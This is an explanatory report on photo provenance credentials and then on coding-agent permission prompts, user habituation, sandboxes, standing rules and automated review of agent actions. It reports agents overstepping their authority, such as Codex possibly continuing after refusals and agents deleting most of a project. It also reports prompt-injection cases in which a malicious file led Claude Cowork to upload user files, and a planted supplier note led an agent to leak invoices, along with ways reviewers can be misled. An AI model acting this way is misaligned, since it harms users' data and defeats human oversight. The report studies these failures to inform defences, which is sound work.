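One solution is for many companies to adopt content credentials together. Project Reynir, a Norwegian collaboration of newsrooms, technology companies and universities, aims to bring C2PA to 80% of the country's media industry. The project's report, Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms*, argues for a single shared icon, so that readers have to learn it only once. A national market with a few large publishers is probably easier to coordinate than the worldwide market for cameras.

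### When the label counts against the signer

In 2024 Instagram began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures, using what it called industry-standard indicators, and photographers complained that the label was appearing on real photos. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* reports a series of tests. In one, the tester used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust from a film photo, and Instagram labelled the photo. An older Photoshop tool could have removed the speck just as well without triggering the label.

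Instagram's label depended on what the software had written into the file, not on how much of the picture was artificial. Generative Fill added C2PA data. Lightroom's Generative Remove, which also uses generative AI, did not yet do so, and pictures edited with it got no label. A picture generated entirely with the online version of Stable Diffusion got no label either. Instagram labelled a picture from Meta's own generator when the tester uploaded it, but did not label a screenshot of the same picture.

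Honest photographers therefore had a reason to strip the credentials from their pictures, which took seconds. Adobe responded that platforms should reserve such labels for wholly generated pictures and let people view the full record for edited ones. Instagram now places some of its AI labels only in a post's description, so fewer viewers see them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo had a process for creators to appeal when their human-made work was mislabelled as AI.

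Photographers have good reason to worry about the label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it. LeeYouk also interviewed a producer of finance content for Instagram who had used generative fill to adapt pictures to a layout and had not disclosed it. The producer considered the edits minor and feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. LeeYouk interviewed only two creators, but this fear is consistent with the experiments.

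If disclosure lowers trust, people who disclose are worse off than people who used the same tools and kept quiet. A safeguard that relies on voluntary records then loses the users whose records are most informative.

### What credentials do for readers' trust

By contrast, signing real photographs increased trust in news platforms, at least in an experiment. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested credentials on 6,114 adults for Project Reynir, about 2,000 each in Norway, Britain and the United States. Each participant read previews of six news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. Some previews had no credentials, while others showed only a logo, a logo with the picture's source, date and place, or a full record that included edits and how the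 newsroom had verified the picture.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the outlet on a seven-point scale. Without credentials the average was about 3.9. The logo alone raised it by 0.13 points, the source details by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50. In the United States the logo alone had no effect. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones.

The effect is modest, and it is probably smaller outside the laboratory, since the mock-ups displayed the credentials prominently beneath each picture. All the pictures were real, so the experiment can't show whether credentials help readers tell real pictures from fakes. Readers trusted an outlet more when it gave details, but a dishonest outlet could give them too. Trattner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on social media in which provenance labels helped people spot manipulated content but also lowered their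 trust in credible sources.

These findings don't contradict Schilke and Reimann's. The Norwegian team told readers that a photographer had taken the picture, while Schilke and Reimann's participants learned that somebody had used AI. The same manifest can record both facts, as it does when a photographer removes dust with an AI tool. The platform's wording then largely decides whether signing helps or harms her.

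Readers also have to notice the credentials. In a separate study, Project Reynir and the broadcaster TV 2 tested a new icon on 2,032 people. Sixty per cent did not notice it, and 28% identified it specifically. Most people (79%) understood it to mean that more information was available, and only 5% took it as a sign of verified authenticity. Of those tested, 72% found the information behind the icon useful for judging whether a picture was authentic. Participants in the trust experiment saw that information directly, but readers of a news site first have to see the icon and click on it.

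The chain from camera to reader can be treated as a multiplication. Suppose, with invented figures for everything except the last step, that editing software preserves the manifest on 90% of a photographer's pictures, her publishers keep or renew it on 50% of those, websites show an icon on 40% of what remains, and 28% of readers notice the icon:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.28 = 5%

The figure would rise to 5.6% if she switched to software that never loses a manifest, and to 12.6%, without any effort from her, if every website showed the icon. She pays the same for her licence and her camera in each case.

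### Signing every photo by default

Phones can spare the signer much of the expense and effort. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach credentials to every photo taken with their own camera app. The owner doesn't buy a licence, register or make any decision about a picture. Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos* reports that Google's design lets people verify a photo without learning personal data about its owner. Google says that viewers who open the "About" panel of an ordinary Pixel 10 photo in Google Photos see that a camera captured it.

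Samsung chose a narrower default for its Galaxy S25 phones, which added credentials only to photos that their owners had edited with AI. PetaPixel called this backward because it is much easier to prove that a photo is real than to prove that one is fake. Credentials on those phones also can't help an owner whose real photo somebody doubts, because they only mark photos as altered.

Apple's version, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro (Apple, 2026), requires more of the user. She has to choose Reference mode before taking the photo so that the sensor signs the raw picture. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that she can later ask Apple's servers to turn the signed data into a viewable image with Apple's signature. Gregory, of WITNESS, praises the design because every photo gets the same Apple signature, so nobody has to reveal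 her identity to prove that a photo is genuine. The signed version also keeps anything she later erases from the ordinary photo, which matters if she erased a face.

A photo often becomes important only after someone takes it. A passer-by who photographs an accident on a Pixel 10 gets signed photos automatically. An iPhone owner gets them only if she has switched to Reference mode, which people rarely think to do when something unexpected happens. Sony's cameras fall between the two, signing every still photo once the owner has paid for the feature and set it up.

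Apple's signature is also separate from C2PA, so a newsroom that has prepared its system for one standard now has another to consider. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) covers discussions in which developers pointed out that someone could photograph a fake on a screen and get a genuine signature. Sony tries to prevent this by using depth data to check that the subject is three-dimensional, though the check is sometimes inconclusive.

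If most phones signed every photo, readers might start to distrust photos without a signature. IPTC hopes for this, because a forger could then no longer succeed just by removing the credentials. The World Privacy Forum lists the same effect among its concerns, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats missing credentials as no evidence either way. While platforms strip credentials from most uploads, the neutral reading is fairer, because a rule against unsigned photos would penalize photographers who had signed theirs, people with older phones, and witnesses who removed their credentials so that nobody could find them.

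## Agent permission prompts: how repeated approval becomes a reflex

A permission prompt protects a developer only if she reads it and refuses bad requests. Unlike a camera that signs every photo automatically, it takes some of her attention each time it appears. Most requests are harmless, and after approving enough of them she may stop reading the prompts.

### One request and its possible answers

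When a developer asks a coding agent to replace one word in a file, the agent writes a command, and the software around it pauses to show her the command for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these approval prompts from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The command is a short script that checks whether the file exists, changes the word with a text-editing tool called sed, and searches the file to confirm the change. Someone who doesn't know sed would struggle to tell that the script does nothing else.

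The user can approve the command once, approve it permanently, or refuse it. Some systems also let the user edit the command before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In the Codex example, permanent approval covers every later command that starts with "sed -i", which overwrites a file. The request was about one word in one file, but permanent approval lets the agent change any file it can reach with that tool.

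Refusing a permission request leaves the task unfinished, and the agent will usually look for another way to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests. One had refused several from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

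Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before running commands or changing files unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic then began making automated review the default for most subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of the evidence on permission prompts predates that change.

### What a session's prompts cost

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions, and the agent takes around ten actions for each, sometimes more than a hundred. That makes about forty actions in an ordinary session and several hundred in a long one. Users see fewer prompts than actions because agents can usually read project files without asking, but Zhong and colleagues still describe sessions with hundreds of prompts.

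In an invented example, a developer gets 100 prompts each working day, needs ten seconds to read one properly, and values her time at $60 an hour. Over 250 working days she spends 69 hours reading them, worth about $4,200. If one request in 5,000 would do damage, she gets five of those a year, and reading every prompt is worthwhile only if each of the five would otherwise cost her more than about $830. A developer whose agent can reach a production database could easily lose that much, but someone working on a hobby project with a recent backup probably could not.

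If a developer approves each request after one second without reading it, she still spends seven hours a year on prompts and prevents almost no damage. She would be better off switching them off, since she would save that time and have nearly the same protection.

The calculation leaves out the interruption. The agent does no work while it waits for an answer, so the developer can't leave it alone for an hour. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Speed is the main attraction of these tools. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 80% gave completing tasks faster as a reason for using them.

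### Habituation in browsers and phones

Researchers studied habituation long before coding agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises a brain-scanning experiment in which people repeatedly saw security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre dropped at the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break from the warning, and changing the warning's appearance countered the decline. If the effect begins in how people see a warning, a developer can't fully prevent it by trying to be careful.

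*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) covers a 2019 study in which Busse and colleagues repeated a laboratory experiment on habituation to security warnings, this time with money at stake, and did not reproduce the original data. They also changed the method and the statistical test, so the result doesn't show whether people stay alert when they have something to lose.

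Evidence from ordinary use is more encouraging about warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in May and June 2013. People clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, but 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

These differences fit what users had learned from earlier warnings. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that a website had a configuration error. Firefox also remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed its warning again on every visit. Repetition may not explain the whole gap between the two browsers, because getting past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. But Akhawe and Felt also found that people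 who saw warnings more often paid them less attention, and that technically skilled users seemed to ignore them more. A permission prompt resembles Chrome's certificate warning in that it appears often and is usually about something harmless, and its readers are mostly technically skilled.

Phone permissions show that people can also fail to understand a request they do read. In 2011, just before installing an app, Android users saw a list of everything it requested access to and had to accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling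 an installation because of its permissions, so the list protected a minority.

Even developers can find a command hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. A developer who reads the prompt carefully but doesn't open the file still doesn't know what code she is approving.

### What Claude Code's records show

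The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts dates from March 2026. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%. When Claude Code asked users to approve a written plan before starting a larger task, they rejected 39% of the plans.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules are very broad. Five per cent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run anything through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule has almost the same effect as the first, because the agent can put any action, including deleting files, into a Python script. The share of users with a rule of their own was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

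By the definition of abandonment used for other safeguards, these users have abandoned the prompt for shell commands, which can do the most damage. They may not see it that way because they still get prompts for other actions. Others have gone further and started sessions with the checks switched off, which was the case for 25% of interactive sessions. The checks may be unnecessary on an isolated test machine, but Anthropic does not report how many of these sessions ran on one.

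The settings also affect what the approval rate measures. Rules remove routine requests from the count, and sessions without checks aren't counted. The remaining prompts should therefore be less routine and their readers somewhat more careful, which would lower the approval rate, but it rose by four points. Newer models may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently in the two reports, but growing inattention would also raise the rate.

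### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful user should approve. Suppose two developers each see 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, and both approve 97%. The first reads every prompt and refuses the ten dangerous requests, plus another 290 because she would prefer a different approach. The second follows only the general direction of the work. He refuses 300 requests that take the agent off course and approves all ten dangerous ones.

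The contrast with plans is suggestive, but it has the same weakness. People reject a plan because they want something else built, which happens far more often than an agent proposing a harmful command. A plan is also written in ordinary language and comes before the work has started, and the developer will have to work with the result. The 39% shows that the same users examine some of the agent's requests closely, but not how many commands they would refuse if they examined those too.

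Experiments can include a known set of bad requests, which usage records lack. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Thirty-four participants who had to approve each action received 238 such requests in total and approved 96 (40%). With so few actions to supervise, they had little time to grow tired, so many of these mistakes probably came from misjudging the request. Fatigue seems to add to the problem in longer sessions. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, and they refused fewer as the sessions went on.

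### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. In the same group, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request.

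One interviewee described habituation almost exactly as the laboratory studies would predict. The interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Most respondents said they were selective, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This saves effort, but it can miss dangerous requests that aren't recognisable at a glance, such as a deletion inside a script.

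Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An option such as "don't ask again" makes this mistake easy because it offers a permanent answer when the developer most wants the interruptions to end, and she may choose it for that reason alone.

The survey probably overstates how carefully people handle permissions, because respondents reported their own habits and may care about permissions more than most people do. More than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts and online communities.

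Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones. Of the remaining respondents, 64% often approved at least one type this way. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

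Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code and approving actions are separate tasks. Code remains in the project, where the developer can check it later, but a command may send a file to a stranger and leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review, though this may reflect the kind of person who inspects diffs more than the effect of the habit.

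Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

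These are correlations from a volunteer sample, so they don't show that awareness makes people careless. But they make it doubtful that better warnings about incidents would solve the problem. The employees Adams and Sasse interviewed in the 1990s often broke password rules because they misunderstood the threat. Developers who approve requests without reading them mostly know the threat, but still can't or won't give every request the time it needs.

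### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. In each report, they looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review, and a report could have several causes.

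The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, which many developers call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the prompt included too little information about what the command would do. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

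The reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because they include only the sessions that ended badly enough for somebody to write about them. Nobody counted the sessions that ended well or the disasters that a prompt prevented. The reports do show the limits of prompts, because the other 185 had causes besides the user's review. Some programs let an agent write anywhere in the project without asking, and an agent blocked from reading a file with one tool can often read it with another, so even a developer who read every prompt would have missed these problems.

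### Whether experienced users stop supervising

Salerno's interviews and survey suggest that some people supervise less as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions, found that they also supervise differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

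Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. A new user checks each action before it happens and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the experienced user has dropped the prompt but still supervises the agent. Anthropic therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, since they would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

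Less favourable explanations of these figures are also possible. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect the time people took to change the setting. People who reached 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, and may have differed from other users from the start.

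The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Developers in Wu's survey gave similar answers, with 65% intervening when the agent misunderstood the task but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users are clearly watching whether the agent is doing the right job, but these answers are weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful command during a job that was otherwise going well.

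Interrupting also works only if the developer notices the problem in time and can undo it. Software suits this kind of supervision better than most work because developers can test the result and restore earlier versions of their code. But in Zhong's reports of actual harm and demonstrated attacks, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

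## Replacing the prompt: sandboxes, standing rules and automated review

An agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can interrupt it, so a developer who has stopped reading prompts needs something else to prevent the worst actions. Agent makers and researchers have tried four designs. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, standing rules let the user decide in advance, and automated review hands each decision to another model. Consequence-based prompts still ask the user, but describe what the action would lead to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. A sandbox mainly limits the damage, while the other three designs try to make failure less likely.

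### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated space in which the agent can act without asking permission. Claude Code has had one since October 2025, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how it works. The operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder, and a separate program lets it connect only to approved sites. Each limit depends on the other, because an agent with free network access could send the developer's login keys to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file could remove the network limit.

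The developer turns the sandbox on with one command and can allow more folders or sites. After that she sees a prompt only when the agent tries to cross a limit. The limits also apply to every script the agent starts, which makes it safer to run an unread file such as setup.py. The script can't change files outside the project or contact an unapproved site.

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, the developer in the earlier example would get 16 prompts a day instead of 100 and spend 11 hours a year reading them instead of 69. The 84% refers to prompts, not accidents, and Anthropic's engineers may set up a sandbox better than most people do. OpenAI has similar data on Codex, which runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*,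 Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 9,280 of a typical 10,000 Codex actions inside the company stayed within the sandbox.

The user has to configure the sandbox. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs its own settings, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A developer whose tests call an outside service has to open the sandbox for it, and she is most likely to allow too much access when she is in a hurry.

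A sandbox also doesn't prevent damage inside it. The agent has to write to the project folder to be useful, so it can destroy the project too. A sandbox would not have saved the Cursor user who lost 90% of his project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that the agent's file-editing tools, and any outside tools the developer has connected, still run directly on her machine. To cover those, she has to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one).

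Approved sites leave another gap, because approving a site means approving everything it can do. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes how a malicious file caused Claude Cowork, an agent whose users are mostly not developers, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic has since tied that connection to the user's own session.

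Still, a sandbox that blocks unknown destinations can stop a harmful action even when the user has requested it. In a test that InfoQ reports, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch login credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A permission prompt would hardly have helped, because the employee wanted the action, and a reviewer checking for the user's consent would have found it.

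### Standing rules

In Claude Code, a developer writes a standing rule as a pattern, such as "allow every command that starts with python", and the software applies it mechanically. The rule takes seconds to write, but it also covers commands she has not seen. Many Claude Code users write very broad rules, and so do OpenAI's staff. A sizeable minority of the staff let Codex run all Python commands outside the sandbox, and one had given standing approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

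Rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, might suit people who don't know what a shell command is. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study mentioned earlier in which one group approved every action. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. Seven of the assistant's actions went beyond the day's goals, including buying $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and announcing publicly that she was travelling.

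Participants in one group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Blocked actions beyond the task | Total time, including setup |
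|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review that asks when in doubt | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least. The difference from approving every action was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the pattern was the same among the participants originally assigned, and the gap was larger.

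The participants' rules mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 actions beyond the task prompted them for a decision, and they approved 133 and refused 66. The "allow" rules let another 15 actions through and the "never" rules stopped 31, so 97 of the 245 were blocked in total.

People with rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with two-fifths among people who saw every action. Selection explains part of this gap, because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and did not get those prompts. It can't explain the whole gap, since the rules group also let more through in total. People who have just set limits may assume that whatever reaches them has already passed a check, but Yan's data can't show whether this is the reason.

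Participants most clearly missed a chance to use a "never" rule with private information. Every action of this type went beyond the task, so the rule would have blocked nothing they needed, yet 23 of 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known this when they wrote the rule. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required. The rules saved so little time that the difference could be due to chance, though people write their rules only once and would save more over a longer period.

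Rules in everyday language also need software that can tell which category an action belongs to. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. These errors did not affect the participants, because Yan had assigned the categories by hand. A real product might therefore protect its users less well than the experiment did.

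Software can derive firmer rules from people's past choices, so that they don't have to foresee everything. Yan proposes that once a pattern appears, the software suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, instead tried to predict the user's answer. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools, for example to book a flight. Their predictor combined each person's earlier answers with those of people who had answered similarly.

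It matched the user's choice in 85.1% of cases. When limited to high-confidence predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time, but these covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. For a user with no history it was right 66.9% of the time, and answers about one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%. About 69% of the choices in the data were to share, so a program that approved everything would have been right slightly more often for a new user, but it would also have shared everything the user wanted to withhold.

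The test used only cases in which people had chosen "always share" or "never share", leaving out the requests they wanted to decide each time, which are probably the hardest to predict. An accurate prediction may also be a bad decision, because nearly all participants agreed at least once to share data that the task did not need, and a predictor that learns from careless approvals will repeat them. Salerno and colleagues had the same worry about "don't ask again".

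### Automated review

In automated review, a separate model checks the agent's actions and allows or blocks them. The user only has to choose this mode, and for many users it is now the default. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had already set another. It also stopped charging these subscribers for the reviewer's computing. In October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. Large companies on Enterprise plans had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could examine the change.

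Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read files without review, and edit them inside the project, where the developer can usually restore an earlier version. It sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. For the remaining actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds these so that the reviewer can't be swayed by the agent's arguments or by instructions planted in the content.

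The review has two steps. A fast check flags anything that might be harmful, and a slower one reasons through the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second step also raised the share of missed cases among the 52 real examples of overreach from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases).

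In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, yet the reviewer could treat the request as permission. This mistake is hard to fix because a stricter reading of consent would block more of what users want, and Anthropic had found no change to the instructions that was worth the extra blocking.

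When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to finish the task. The user gets prompts again if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex has a similar design, in which the reviewer examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Of the 10,000 actions Trębacz and colleagues describe, it examined 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

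Both companies have tested their reviewers against attacks. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent goes too far, and 99.3% of attempts to steal data or run hostile code through planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues still found ways to mislead it. They also warn that it can't be relied on against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with invented harmful actions, and the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

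### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare automated review with human review, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

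Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 of them (89%). Automated review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate did not change with session length.

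With the six extra catches, a tester working alongside the reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Research on habituation predicts the decline over time, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The decline accounts for only part of the failure, because people who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer interruptions alone would not have made most of them careful.

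The testers probably did worse than developers would on their own projects. The code was not theirs, they had nothing to lose if it disappeared, and they may have assumed that nobody would let a paid study do real damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people grow more careful after a scare. The commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier for both the testers and the reviewer to catch. Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, designed the comparison.

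The automated reviewer's result is easier to believe because it is close to the 83% that Anthropic measured on real overreach and the 90.3% that OpenAI measured on invented cases. The human result is harder to generalize. Anthropic concedes that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully.

Reading prompts carefully is also worth less when an automated reviewer already stops some dangerous requests. In the earlier example, reading every prompt paid if each of the year's five dangerous requests would cost the developer more than about $830. If a reviewer stops 83% of them, careful reading can prevent only the remaining 0.85 a year, and the threshold rises to about $4,900 per request. Damage to a live customer database could still cost more than that.

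### Results from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

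Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work. But users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, gives a reason to suspect that the work differed. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, switches from automated review to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

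### Why people did better in Yan's study

In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action refused 59.6% of the requests that went too far, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Habituation can't be the main reason for the difference, because Anthropic's testers refused only 17% even early on. It may still have played some part, since Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in about two and a half minutes and had little time to get used to them.

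The instructions probably mattered more. Yan's consent screen asked people to answer carefully, and the introduction said their job was to make decisions while supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code, so the prompts interrupted the task they cared about. Yan's participants also had many more chances to practise, because seven of 18 requests went too far, whereas Anthropic planted one such request in a whole session. And they read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages" instead of shell commands.

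The two studies also counted different things as mistakes. One counted clearly dangerous commands, which nobody wants. Yan counted actions that the user hadn't requested, but a traveller may be glad of insurance she forgot to ask for. Nearly nine in ten of Yan's participants who saw every action approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many who approved it may have decided they wanted it.

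Automated review also did a different job in each study. Yan's reviewer sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, so the 53.9% measures the users' refusals, not the reviewer's ability to spot problems. If it had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the user needed, including the $35 ride to the airport that she had asked for. Claude Code's reviewer blocks first and lets the agent look for another way, which works for code because there is often a safer command, but there may be no other way to get to the airport.

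A design that passes doubtful cases to the user therefore depends on how well she judges them. In Yan's study, the user approved 46% of those cases, even though the reviewer had picked out exactly the right ones. If she approved as readily as Anthropic's testers, a good reviewer that always asked her would protect her little better than no reviewer.

### Prompts that show consequences

If the remaining prompts matter so much, they should be easier to judge. A dangerous action can look harmless on its own. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name isn't suspicious, so an ordinary prompt gives her no reason to refuse.

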